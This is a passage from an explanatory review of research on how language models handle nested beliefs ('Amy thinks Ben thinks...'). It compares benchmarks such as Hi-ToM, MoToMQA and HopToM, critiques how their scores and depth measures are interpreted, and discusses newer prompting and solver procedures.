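The scores depend heavily on the test. In June 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered about 58% of Hi-ToM's questions, which go up to order four. In January 2024, it correctly judged 89% of the statements about mental states in the test that Street and colleagues modelled on the Imposing Memory Task. Guessing explains part of the gap, since Hi-ToM offers 15 answers to each question and the other test only two. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the share it knows is

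(score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

This gives 55% for Hi-ToM and 77% for the other test, so a large difference remains. The stories in the two tests are also very different.

### Five characters who lie

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adapted a program that wrote stories in the style of the Sally-Anne test. Five characters enter a room where an object lies in a container. One after another, each either moves the object or leaves it alone, then goes out. A story has one to three rounds of this. The program also adds irrelevant sentences, such as one about a character who likes a red container. The stories average 26 lines, compared with 9 in ToMi.

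In half of the stories, characters talk after leaving the room, and everything they say about the object is a lie. They may speak to everyone or privately to one person. Rules in the prompt determine who believes the lies. Listeners trust a speaker who left the room after they did, because that speaker may have seen later moves. Everyone knows the order in which people left, and liars don't believe their own lies.

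In one story, William and then Charlotte leave while a carrot is in a red basket. Noah moves it to a green envelope, and Hannah, the last to leave, moves it back to the basket. Charlotte then announces that the carrot is in the green envelope, and Hannah privately tells her that it is in a blue container. Under the rules, William thinks the carrot is in the envelope and Charlotte thinks it is in the blue container, although it is in the red basket.

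Because of the lies, a model can't rely only on the object's first and last locations. The lies also make the right answer depend on an artificial rule. Someone who knows that everybody in the room tends to lie might reasonably believe none of them. He and colleagues reported no human scores, so their experiment doesn't show how many readers would apply the rules as intended.

Each story has five questions, from where the carrot really is to where Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks it is. The table shows the percentage of all questions that each of four models answered correctly. They gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation.

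| Model | Answer only, no lies | Answer only, lies | With explanation, no lies | With explanation, lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.4% | 55.8% | 64.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude-instant | 49.3% | 42.0% | 52.3% | 40.3% |
| Guanaco 65B | 33.3% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.7% | 26.3% | 35.7% | 35.3% |

GPT-4 answered nearly all the order-zero questions correctly but averaged about 48% on questions about beliefs. At order four, it scored somewhat above 20%.

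He and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning helped little, perhaps because a lie could cause an error in an early step that spoiled all the later ones. But in their sample prompt, they tell the model to think step by step and then to "provide the answer first, and then explain it". A model writes its text in order, so an explanation that follows the answer can't improve that answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much reasoning before answering would have helped.

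They also calculated joint accuracy, a stricter score that counts an answer as correct only if the model also answered every lower-order question about the same story correctly. Joint accuracy fell from nearly perfect at order zero to nearly zero at order four. But it can never rise with order. A model that got 80% right at every order, with errors scattered at random, would have a joint accuracy of 80% at order zero and 33% at order four. Ordinary accuracy also fell sharply, so deeper questions were harder for these models, but the joint scores exaggerate the decline.

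Many of GPT-4's errors look like answers that follow only part of the chain of beliefs in the question. It gave the same answer to the fourth-order question as to the first-order one in 60% of cases, but the correct answers matched in only 22%. For second-order questions, the figures were 72% and 31%. In three-round stories, GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was the first or last container mentioned.

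He et al. read 300 explanations by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and found five common kinds of error. The models skipped layers of the question, contradicted common sense, confused the order of events, made up details, or inferred causes that didn't exist. GPT-4 seldom made the last two kinds of error but still made the others. For example, when asked where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is, GPT-4 named the place where Jack had last seen the carrot. An explanation written after the answer may not reveal how the model reached it, so the repeated answers are better evidence that GPT-4 was skipping layers.

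### GPT-3 and seven-layer stories

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Does reading words help you to read minds?*, used text versions of the four stories that O'Grady and colleagues had filmed. They recruited 128 students and kept 117, excluding nine who had taken notes and two who had failed easy questions. Each story had seven questions about mental states, from order one to order seven, and seven about other nested relationships, such as possession.

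Some students chose between two continuations of the story, while others saw only one and judged whether it was consistent with the story. Jones and colleagues added the single-continuation format because seeing two options side by side shows the reader which link in the chain matters. Students scored 85% with two options and 81% with one, and they did better than chance at every order in both formats. Their accuracy declined as the order rose, unlike in the filmed version.

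Jones and colleagues took the small difference between the formats as evidence that students weren't using shortcuts. But one shortcut remains when there is only one option. For example, one continuation is that Megan knows that Stephen doesn't know that Elaine knows how Bernard feels. A reader who remembers only that Stephen is unaware of something about Elaine could accept this continuation without considering what Megan knows. When Wilson and colleagues wrote fifth-order questions on which most such shortcuts failed, unaided readers got about 15% right.

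The researchers then tested GPT-3 (text-davinci-002, the instruction-trained version that Trott and colleagues had also used) by calculating how probable it found each of the two continuations. A long or unusual continuation is improbable after any story, so they corrected for this. In essence, they measured how much the story raised the probability of each continuation:

log p(continuation given the story) − log p(continuation without it)

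GPT-3 was marked correct when it gave the correct continuation the higher value. It scored 73% on questions about mental states, and 87% of the students scored higher. On questions up to order four, it averaged 86%, close to the students' 87%. These averages imply that on orders five to seven it scored about 56%, compared with about 82% for the students and 50% for guessing.

GPT-3 stayed above 80% on the relationship questions through order seven, so long nested sentences can't explain its trouble with mental states. The relationship questions weren't simply easier either, since students did about equally well on both kinds. This is good evidence of a specific weakness, but it comes from only four plots. Each story and its questions came both as dialogue and as narrative, so GPT-3 answered 16 questions about mental states at each order. It got 12 of the 16 right at order two, which was not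 reliably better than guessing, yet it did better at orders three and four. The experiment therefore can't establish the highest order it could handle.

GPT-3's probabilities also correlated only weakly with which questions students got right (r = 0.14). The model and the students were probably relying on different information, even up to order four, where their average scores matched. Jones and colleagues concluded that people draw on more than word statistics. Trott and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in their study of simpler false-belief stories.

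### GPT-4 and the adult standard

Street and colleagues, including Robin Dunbar, who helped create the Imposing Memory Task, called their test MoToMQA. It has seven stories of about 200 words each, on subjects such as infidelity and competition at work. Each story comes with 20 statements to judge true or false, 140 in all. Half the statements concern mental states, and the rest concern facts and contain a similar number of claims, to check whether a reader has understood the story and can cope with long sentences. Street and colleagues count the person answering as the first level, so their levels two to six are orders one to five when the respondent isn't counted.

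In April 2023 the researchers collected 29,259 responses from adults in the United Kingdom whose first language was English. Each person read one story and judged one statement, so nobody could learn from earlier questions. Only some people could see the story while answering, and half the versions of the question had "false" before "true", so each statement appeared in four conditions. On average, about 52 people judged each statement in each condition.

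The researchers gave five models the same statements, also in four conditions: two prompts, each with "true" or "false" first. They used direct prompting and compared the probabilities of the two words, adding together different capitalisations:

P(true) = p(True, true, TRUE) / [p(True, true, TRUE) + p(False, false, FALSE)]

A value above 50% counted as "true". This forced choice removes the caution that lowered GPT-4's score so much on the faux pas stories, and it prevents the model from writing out any reasoning before it answers.

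LaMDA, a Google model with 35 billion parameters, answered "true" to every statement and scored 50%, because half the statements were true. PaLM, a larger Google model, answered "true" 73% of the time when that word came first in the question and 47% when it came second. The order also affected GPT-3.5's answers, but it hardly changed those of GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM. The table, from the preprint by Street and colleagues, shows accuracy on statements about mental states.

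| Order (level in the study) | People, majority verdict | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | PaLM | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2nd) | 96% | 100% | 100% | 64% | 54% |
| 2 (3rd) | 93% | 95% | 95% | 55% | 52% |
| 3 (4th) | 82% | 73% | 79% | 59% | 57% |
| 4 (5th) | 98% | 82% | 77% | 61% | 59% |
| 5 (6th) | 82% | 93% | 71% | 57% | 41% |

Overall, people scored 90.4%, GPT-4 88.6% and Flan-PaLM 84.3%. The difference between people and GPT-4 was not statistically significant (p = 0.52), but the difference between people and Flan-PaLM was (p = 0.017).

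Street and colleagues highlight in their abstract that GPT-4 outscored adults at the sixth level, which is order five. GPT-4 gave 52 correct answers out of 56 (92.9%), compared with 46 for people (82.1%), but their significance test found no reliable difference. Given these totals, the p-value must have been between about 0.07 and 0.18. At order four, people gave 55 correct answers and GPT-4 gave 46, a significant difference (p = 0.012). That p-value is consistent with people alone being right ten times and GPT-4 alone being right once. The abstract doesn't mention this result, which is the only reliable difference between GPT-4 and people at any single order.

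Even that result is weaker than it looks, because the 56 answers at each order come from 14 statements, each tested in four conditions. The conditions barely affected the people or GPT-4, so the four answers to a statement mostly repeat one another. Repetition helps detect a model like PaLM, which is swayed by word order, but it doesn't provide 56 independent pieces of evidence. GPT-4's lead at order five is equivalent to one and a half statements, and people's lead at order four to two and a quarter. If people had been right and GPT-4 wrong on three statements, and the reverse had never happened, the p-value would be 0.25.

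### A crowd against one model

The human score is based on the majority's answers, which filters out many individual mistakes. GPT-4's mistakes were not filtered out this way, so nearly matching the human score could be more impressive than nearly matching a typical adult.

Pooling answers by majority also changes what counts as a human error. It removes careless mistakes by a few people and leaves only the statements on which at least half of the respondents disagreed with the test's writers. Such a statement may require an inference that most adults fail to make, or its official answer may be debatable. When GPT-4 "exceeded" adults at order five, it agreed with the writers more often than the majority of respondents did, which could mean better reasoning only if the writers were right.

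The researchers had tried to remove ambiguous statements beforehand. In a pilot with 1,440 people, they found 17 statements with low scores, and they reworded 14 of these and one story. This adapted the test to human readers, and nobody made similar changes for models, so the revision may have favoured people slightly.

### Why would deeper questions be easier?

In this test, people's accuracy rose from 82% at order three to 98% at order four (p = 0.004), then fell back to 82%. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% at order three to 93% at order five (p = 0.006). If each extra layer added work, accuracy should fall as the order rises.

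Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different mental process at order four, and that GPT-4 may have learned the resulting pattern of accuracy from its training text. They doubt that the test statements caused the rise in accuracy, because Flan-PaLM's scores kept falling. But it is hard to see how ordinary text would teach a model where people's accuracy dips and recovers.

A simpler explanation would be that a few of the order-three statements were unusually hard. Misjudging one statement in all four conditions lowers the score at its order by 7 points. People, GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM all did worse at order three than at order two, as one would expect if some of the statements were difficult. After the pilot, the researchers left two low-scoring statements unchanged, one of them at order three, because they thought the participants had not paid attention. Street and colleagues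 looked for anything unusual about the order-three statements and found nothing, but a statement can be hard to judge without having a visible flaw. Wilson and colleagues also showed, for the Imposing Memory Task, that a long statement can be easy if part of the chain is enough to settle it.

### Does the training explain the difference between models?

People, GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM scored 97.5%, 94.3% and 93.6% on the factual statements, better than they did on mental states. PaLM and GPT-3.5 scored only 59.6% and 62.9% on the factual statements, where guessing would score 50%. Neither model was good at facts or mental states, although Street and colleagues describe both as good at facts but poor at mental states. Their low scores on mental states may therefore reflect trouble with the task as a whole.

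PaLM and Flan-PaLM have the same size and initial training, but Google trained Flan-PaLM further to follow instructions. Flan-PaLM scored 25 points higher on questions about mental states and 34 points higher on questions about facts. Street and colleagues suggest that large models may need such training before they can show theory of mind. But the extra training evidently made the model better at answering true-or-false questions about a story, and the experiment can't show that it gave any additional help with mental states.

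Max van Duijn and colleagues found a similar divide in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), which compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10. The tests included two stories adapted from the Imposing Memory Task. According to Street and colleagues, the models with instruction training reached the children's level and the others did not. Van Duijn and colleagues suggested that this training resembles childhood, when people reward cooperative behaviour and children learn to take another person's perspective as a by-product. Jones and colleagues' results also fit this pattern. Text-davinci-002 scored 73% on questions about mental states, while the original davinci, a model of the same size without the instruction training, scored 65%. The training can't have raised the score mainly by helping the model understand the task, since the original davinci already scored 95% on the non-mental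 questions.

Street and colleagues claimed in the 2024 preprint that the best models had developed "a generalised capacity for ToM", but they removed that phrase before the journal published the paper in January 2026. In both versions they declined to conclude that the scores reflect the cognitive ability called theory of mind. They also acknowledged that shortcuts could explain success on such tests, and that they did not examine how the models arrived at their answers. The test is small and only in English, and its questions are about characters in a story rather than people in a conversation. It also covers both thoughts and feelings, which a model may not handle equally well.

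### Newer models on Hi-ToM

*AutoToM* (2025) reported that higher-order questions were still much harder for GPT-4o. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four later models on 400 Hi-ToM questions, 80 at each order. The table shows their scores when the prompt told them to reason step by step.

| Order | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
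| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 88.8% | 100% | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 92.5% | 88.8% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 68.8% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 71.3% | 83.8% | 85.0% | 58.8% |

All four models did far better at order four than GPT-4 had in 2023. GPT-5.4's lowest score was at order two, though the difference from its order-four score is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 used about 600 tokens per question, and He and colleagues' original prompts averaged about 450. If the 600 include the prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote very little before answering, and extended thinking might have raised its scores.

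Lei and colleagues also built a procedure, RecToM, that works through the question one character at a time. The model first turns the story into a record of who is in the room and where the object is at each point. For the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?", it then writes Amy's version of events, leaving out what she couldn't observe and assuming that she keeps her last belief until she learns otherwise. Next it writes Ben's version, working from Amy's version instead of the full story. The answer is where the cake is at the end of Ben's version. Deeper questions take more rounds of the same step.

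With this procedure, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 answered all 400 questions correctly, and the other two models got at least 98.5% right. GPT-5.4 used about 6,600 tokens per question. The perfect scores show that the models could understand the individual events well enough, and that their earlier errors came largely from combining them. Because the researchers supplied the method and the rules about who can observe what, the scores don't show that the models would reason this way unprompted.

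The researchers also tried a version that still took the characters one at a time but kept only a list of observed events, not the record of facts. GPT-5.4 scored 93% overall, compared with 77.8% under ordinary step-by-step prompting, so it kept about two-thirds of the full version's improvement. Wilson and colleagues had given some participants similar help by letting them build a five-layer question one person at a time.

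Hi-ToM remains a narrow test, with one kind of plot and fixed rules about trust. Lei and colleagues found that on FANToM's conversations, three of the four models did better on second-order questions than on first-order ones when told to reason step by step. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, scored 90.2% on the second-order questions and 77.3% on the first-order ones. Adding a layer evidently doesn't always make a question harder. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports much lower scores for newer models, asked directly, on questions designed so that each layer depends on a different event.

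Developers may also have trained newer models on the published tests. Street and colleagues withheld MoToMQA from their preprint to prevent this, but released it with the journal article. If a model trained after January 2026 scored highly, researchers would therefore need to check it for contamination before comparing its score with GPT-4's.

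## Does a longer chain of "thinks that" require deeper reasoning?

A longer chain often does not require deeper reasoning. Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions each name four people, but in about three quarters of them, one or two events in the story determine what everyone thinks. Shanshan You of Tsinghua University and colleagues give a way to count those events in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, a preprint from October 2026, and apply it to four published tests. They also wrote a new test, HopToM, in which every layer of belief in a question depends on a different event. When four recent models answered its questions directly, their average score fell from 73.5% at order one to 20.0% at order four.

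### Counting events instead of verbs

Suppose Amy, Ben and Carol see a cake in the cupboard. Carol leaves, and Amy and Ben see somebody put the cake in the oven. Then Ben leaves too, and Amy moves the cake to the fridge. Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?

You can find the effective order of this question by starting with the first person named in it and adding the others one at a time, looking at each stage for the latest event that settles the answer.

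| Part of the question | Latest event that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amy thinks | Amy moves the cake to the fridge | the fridge |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks | Amy and Ben see the cake go into the oven | the oven |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks | All three see the cake in the cupboard | the cupboard |

The effective order is the number of different events in the middle column, which is three. This equals the number of layers, so the question has full effective order. If all three people had watched the last move together, that one event would determine every row. The answer would be "the fridge" and the effective order would be one, even though the question would be worded the same way. If Ben and Carol had both left before the cake went into the oven, the effective order would be two.

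In symbols, let s₁ be the latest event that settles the first layer of a question, s₂ the latest event that settles the first two layers together, and so on up to sₖ for all k layers. Then

effective order = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}| ≤ k

where the bars mean "the number of different events in this set".

An event that everybody openly watches together settles what each of them thinks any of the others thinks. If Amy and Ben instead hide behind a door together and watch Carol put the cake in the oven, they know what she thinks, and each knows that the other knows, but Carol doesn't know that they saw her. The event settles what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks, but not what Carol thinks Amy thinks. The researchers therefore record who had access to each event, who knew about whose access, and anyone whom others wrongly believe to have seen it. In their scheme, a belief lasts until a later event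 changes it.

Each row of the table requires a separate search through the whole story. Suppose Amy and Ben see the cake in the cupboard, Ben secretly moves it to the oven, and Carol later tells Amy that it is in the fridge. Amy doesn't know about Ben's move, so she thinks Ben thinks the cake is in the cupboard. Starting from Amy's latest information, Carol's remark, and going back to what Ben last saw before it would give the wrong answer, "the oven".

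### The older tests

Computer programs generated the stories in ToMi, ExploreToM and Hi-ToM, so the researchers could work out each question's effective order from the programs' event logs. The table shows the results for the highest order in each test.

| Test | Order | Questions | Mean effective order | Questions with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
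| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

The ExploreToM figures cover only questions about where something is, from a published sample of stories.

Of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions, 26 depend on one event, 63 on two, 28 on three and only 3 on four. The average is 2.07 events, compared with 1.40 for second-order questions, so two extra layers of "thinks that" add only about two thirds of an event. This may partly explain why the newer models that Lei and colleagues tested did almost as well at order four as at order two. Researchers still use Hi-ToM's labels to measure depth, as Saxena and colleagues did in October 2026.

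An extra layer in Hi-ToM can fail to bring in a new event for three reasons. In 54% of such layers, the added person was part of the same event that had settled an earlier layer, as when Ben and Carol leave together. In 33%, people had seen different parts of the story, but nobody had moved the object in between. In the remaining 13%, a single statement settled several layers. For example, if Ben tells Amy where he thinks Carol thinks the cake is, Amy needs no other evidence about either of them.

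In ExploreToM, 94% of the second-order questions that fell short of full effective order did so because of gaps in which nothing relevant happened. Sclar and colleagues acknowledged that many of their questions don't require the whole story, for instance because a character enters only at the end. They kept these questions to show that models did badly even with them included.

When a question has a low effective order, a correct answer is poor evidence that the respondent kept the layers apart, but it doesn't show that the respondent skipped one. A reader can only know that nobody moved the cake between Carol's exit and Ben's by checking, and a careful reader may well consider each person in turn.

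In Hi-ToM, too, the correct answer to 85% of the fourth-order questions matches the object's real location or the answer to a shorter question that starts with the same person. The Hi-ToM paper compared higher-order answers only with the first-order answer, which is about the last person in the chain, so it missed shortcuts that start with the first person.

### Levels in MoToMQA

*Beyond Belief Nesting* points out that the levels in the test by Street and colleagues count mental states that stand side by side as well as nested ones. For example, "Amy thinks that Ben wants cake and believes that Carol is late" contains three mental states but only two layers, because neither of Ben's is inside the other. The sixth and highest level would correspond to order five if every mental state were nested, but by nesting alone, the statements at the two highest levels have order three or four. GPT-4's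 93% at the top level is therefore not evidence that it could follow five layers.

The mean effective order rises from 1.00 at the lowest level to 2.00 at the highest, and no statement has an effective order above three. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three layers, the story explicitly states what one character thinks about another's thoughts. These figures are less certain than those for the other tests. People wrote the MoToMQA stories, so there were no logs, and the researchers used a language model to identify which event settled each layer. They don't report having people check its answers. Many of the statements also concern wishes and feelings, which are harder to trace to a particular event. The objection about side-by-side mental states doesn't depend on the model's answers, because anyone can check it from the wording.

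### Conflicting answers in Hi-ToM

The published Hi-ToM files contain every question twice, once with a prompt for a direct answer and once with a prompt for an explanation. For 138 of the 600 questions, the two copies list different answers as correct. There are no such conflicts at orders zero and one, but there are 35 at order two, 48 at order three and 55 at order four. He et al. had reported checking the stories, questions and answers by hand.

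A model that gave the same answer to both copies could be right on only one of them when their answer keys conflicted. However well it reasoned, it could score at most 77% across both copies at order four and 88.5% overall. If He and colleagues used the same files, they also scored direct and explained answers against different keys for almost a quarter of the questions.

Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable. Two of the models that Lei and colleagues tested got all 400 questions right with the RecToM procedure, so the selection almost certainly didn't include both copies of conflicting questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.5% with RecToM in their experiment, but only 67.5% when Shanshan You and colleagues ran the procedure on Hi-ToM. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, it scored 92.3% and 70.6%. Different questions, prompts and settings could explain part of the gap,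 but it is as large as many of the gaps that researchers attribute to ability.

### A test with a new event for every layer

To write HopToM, the researchers first decided who would learn what and who would know about it, then chose the questions, and then wrote the stories. The ten basic plots involve such things as secret observation, lies, honest mistakes, and finding out late that somebody else already knew. Each plot has ten variants with different names, settings and objects, and each variant is written as both prose and dialogue, making 200 texts.

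Every text comes with five "certified" questions, one at each order from one to five, and four controls at orders two to five. The certified questions all have full effective order. Most of the controls have a lower effective order. The rest have full effective order, but a simpler question would give the same answer. Respondents write their own answers without seeing any options.

The table shows the scores on the certified questions under direct prompting. The bottom row comes from a small pilot in which people answered questions about only three of the stories.

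| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Average of the models | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| People, without rereading | 58.3% | 31.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

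The models' average falls by 29 points from order one to order two and by 24 points from order three to order four, but hardly changes otherwise. If each new event added a similar amount of work, the decline should be steadier. The unevenness may come from the small number of plots. Each plot supplies a tenth of the questions at every order, so a single awkward one can lower a score by up to ten points.

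Some models also score surprisingly low on first-order questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 40% of them wrong, even though they have no nesting. Something else about the stories or the format must be difficult, and it presumably lowers the scores at higher orders too.

The models did much better when they had time to reason. Working step by step on the prose stories, they averaged 39.3% at order four. With extended thinking, they averaged 60.5% at order four and 57.9% at order five. The 20.0% score therefore reflects how these models do when they must answer immediately, and is a poor estimate of what they can work out.

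Answer options had a much less predictable effect. The researchers gave the models the 900 questions about the prose stories again, this time with seven options each, so random guessing would get about 14% right.

| Model | Without options | With seven options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 30.0% |

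On the certified questions alone, Claude's score rose from 35.2% to 89.2% when it was given answer options. The researchers prefer the scores without options because options let a model eliminate wrong answers. But the wrong options could include the object's real location and the answers to shorter questions, so elimination would still require some understanding of the story. It is also unclear why elimination would help only one of the four models so much. The jump might come from elimination, from a change in how Claude replies, or from the way the researchers marked its open answers. Until the cause is known, its score of 16.0% at order four is weak evidence of how well it follows nested beliefs.

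### Twenty people and three stories

The researchers recruited 20 adults through a Chinese online survey panel. Each participant read three stories and typed answers to all nine questions about each story, without being able to reread it. They took 24 minutes on average.

People answered 33.3% of the certified questions correctly overall. They did much better on the controls than on the certified questions at order two (76.7% against 31.7%) and order four (41.7% against 6.7%, or 4 of 60 answers). At orders three and five, there was almost no difference between the two sets.

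These participants had to remember who had learned what, while a model always has the story in its context, so their low scores may reflect memory as much as reasoning. Wilson and colleagues' participants could reread the stories, and those who also had extra help did much better at order five. The pilot also can't show how the models compare with people in general, because few people took part and they all answered questions about the same three stories.

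Still, we would expect the difference at order four if people often use partial-chain answers. Practice could also have helped, since the controls always came after the certified questions, but it should also have made the controls at orders three and five easier.

The leading models did only slightly better on the controls. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was about 40% on the controls in the prose stories and 33% on certified questions of orders two to five in both formats. If effective order were the main source of difficulty for these models, the gap should be larger. *Beyond Belief Nesting* suggests that this comparison reveals little when a model does poorly on both kinds of question.

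### Which paragraph the answer comes from

The researchers could examine the inner workings of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B because their weights are public. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. While a model was answering, the researchers blocked its attention to one paragraph of the story at a time and measured how much less probable its answer became.

When a model answered correctly, one paragraph usually mattered far more than the others. Hiding the paragraph with the event that settles the whole question made the answer about 18 million times less likely for Gemma and 180,000 times less likely for Qwen3 (drops in log-probability of 16.7 and 12.1). Hiding a paragraph that settles only a shorter part of the question reduced the answer's probability by a factor of less than two.

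Many wrong answers were correct answers to a shorter question. For example, a model asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is might answer with where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is. At order four, these errors made up 75% of Gemma's errors and half of Qwen3's. In 81% of such errors by Gemma and 90% of those by Qwen3, the paragraph that settles the shorter question had the largest effect on the answer. Hiding the paragraph that settles the full question made almost no difference.

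This is good evidence that the models had used information about a shallower belief. The result is also partly expected from the design, because a model that answers "the oven" probably took the word from the paragraph where the cake goes into the oven. The experiment doesn't show why the model stopped at the shallower belief.

It also doesn't settle whether the models work through a chain one person at a time when they succeed. The small effect of the intermediate paragraphs suggests they don't. But the researchers blocked attention only from the question and the answer, so a model could have combined information from several paragraphs while reading the story. In another experiment, they took pairs of third-order questions that differed in one name, and copied parts of the model's internal state from one question to the other. Information about each person seemed to travel from that person's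 name to the end of the question without passing through the other names. The researchers caution that the models might still form intermediate beliefs in some other way.

### Does effective order measure depth?

Effective order measures how many events a question distinguishes, not how many steps are needed to answer it. In the cake story, the answer depends only on the bottom row of the table. Although the question has full effective order, somebody could answer it with one search, by finding when Amy, Ben and Carol were last all together and naming where the cake was then. This rule fails in stories with lies or secret observation, which is a good reason to include them in a test.

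Following only part of the chain also gives the right answer, because Carol herself thinks the cake is in the cupboard. Effective order doesn't capture this because it always starts with the first person in the question. Wilson and colleagues had checked the chain from both ends.

Some certified questions of order two and above have an answer that one could also get from a shorter chain, from the first or last person's own belief, or from the object's real location. Of the two open-weight models, Gemma got 64% of these right and Qwen3 got 56%, but both scored 10% on the questions where none of these shortcuts works. All of these questions had full effective order, so effective order doesn't capture this large difference. Shanshan You and colleagues accept that a high effective order doesn't rule out such shortcuts or show the least computation a respondent needs. They recommend that test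 designers report effective order alongside the ordinary order and include controls for simpler answers.

In HopToM's certified questions, each person added to the chain moves the event that settles the answer earlier in the story. The researchers describe this as a choice, but it mostly follows from their definition. Under their rule, any event that settles what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks also settles what Amy thinks Ben thinks. From the second person on, the latest settling event for a longer chain therefore can't come after the latest one for a shorter chain. If the events must all be different, the longer chain's event must come earlier.

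The answer to a fifth-order question with full effective order must therefore come from an event followed by at least three settling events. A model that tends to name an early location will score higher on such questions than its reasoning ability would justify. The researchers suggest this may be why GPT-6 Sol and Claude scored slightly higher at order five than at order four. They added other events and varied the positions to make the pattern less regular, but no test built on this definition can remove it completely.

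Other measures count different things. Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*, measured difficulty by the number of changes a reader has to track:

T(relevant) + τ × T(everything else)

The first term counts changes to the subject of the question, which may be an object's location or somebody's belief about it. The second counts all the other changes in the story and multiplies that count by a discount τ. These changes still count because a reader has to recognise that they don't matter. If somebody moved the cake five more times before Carol left, this measure would rise, but the effective order would still be three. Stories with many moves are hard to follow even without nested beliefs, so a test designer may want to report both numbers.

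Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, object that the number of states in a situation depends on the observer, because people with different knowledge divide it up differently. This objection applies less to effective order, since splitting an event that everybody watched from start to finish doesn't change the count. But someone still has to decide what counts as evidence for a belief. That is easy when a program moves a carrot between boxes, and much harder when Amy guesses from Ben's expression that he has spoken to Carol. The current definition doesn't cover beliefs that people infer from indirect signs, or beliefs they hold with some doubt.

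There are also mathematical reasons not to expect one number to capture difficulty. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, studied the problem of deciding whether a statement about beliefs is true, given an initial situation and a series of actions. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. It remained hard under most of the combinations they examined of restrictions on things such as the number of people involved. These results concern the worst cases, and the stories in these tests are far simpler.

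A model may also recognise that a question has four layers and still be unable to answer it. *Mind Your Theory* (2024) argues that models fail tests like Hi-ToM because the reasoning is complex, not because they lack theory of mind. It proposes checking this by asking a model for the order of a question. If the model can name the order but can't answer the question, it must have failed after recognising that beliefs were involved. But a model can find the order by counting the verbs in the question, without understanding anyone's beliefs.

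*Beyond Belief Nesting* is only weeks old, and no other team appears to have replicated or responded to it. Its claim about Hi-ToM is the easiest to check, because the stories and the program that generated them are public. The scores on HopToM depend much more on the ten plots, the answer format and the researchers' marking.

### Whose ability does a model with a solver show?

The researchers also built HopTrace, which divides the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model reads the story once and lists its events, noting who learned of each event and who knew which others had learned of it. For each question, the program finds the latest event in the list that settles each part of the chain, then reports the place recorded for the whole chain.

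On the certified questions about the prose stories, HopTrace averaged 76.6% across the four models, compared with 55.2% for step-by-step prompting and 54.9% for RecToM. At order five it scored 81.0%, while no other method averaged more than 42.5%. It used about 4,200 tokens per story, compared with about 165,000 for RecToM. With extended thinking on while the model made the list, HopTrace scored 83.2% at order four and 85.8% at order five.

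The program does the searching, so these scores don't show that the model can resolve a nested question. But the model still has to infer who knows what when it records events. If Amy secretly watches Ben find the cake, the model has to work out that Amy knows what Ben knows and that Ben doesn't know she was watching. When the researchers kept a list of who knew about each event but removed the information about who knew about whom, average accuracy fell by 23.5 points.

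Most of the remaining errors came from the lists that the models made. On a sample of 90 questions, the program answered 73.1% correctly from those lists and 100% from lists that the researchers had prepared. The perfect score shows little about the program, since it applies the same rule that the researchers used to verify the questions. The 73.1% score shows that the models often misunderstood who knew what, even without nested beliefs.

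The researchers then gave the models the rules and had them do the program's part too. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as before, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 29.2% and Gemini 3 Flash to 34.4%. Lei and colleagues had run a similar check on RecToM, in which fixed rules update part of the record. When the models did the updating themselves, their scores on Hi-ToM fell by at most 1.5 points. Some models can therefore carry out the whole procedure if someone else designs it.

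Giving part of the work to a program can also show which skills a test requires. Yi and colleagues had GPT-4o translate stories into a formal language for describing actions, and a program then tracked the resulting situation. On MMToM-QA, which asks about one person's beliefs and goals in a household, GPT-4o's score rose from 61.4% to 88.3%, compared with 82.5% for people. On MuMa-ToM, which involves several people, it rose from 41.8% to 88.8%, compared with 93.5% for people. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on such tests mainly because they misread events and lose track of them, and much less because they reason poorly about beliefs.

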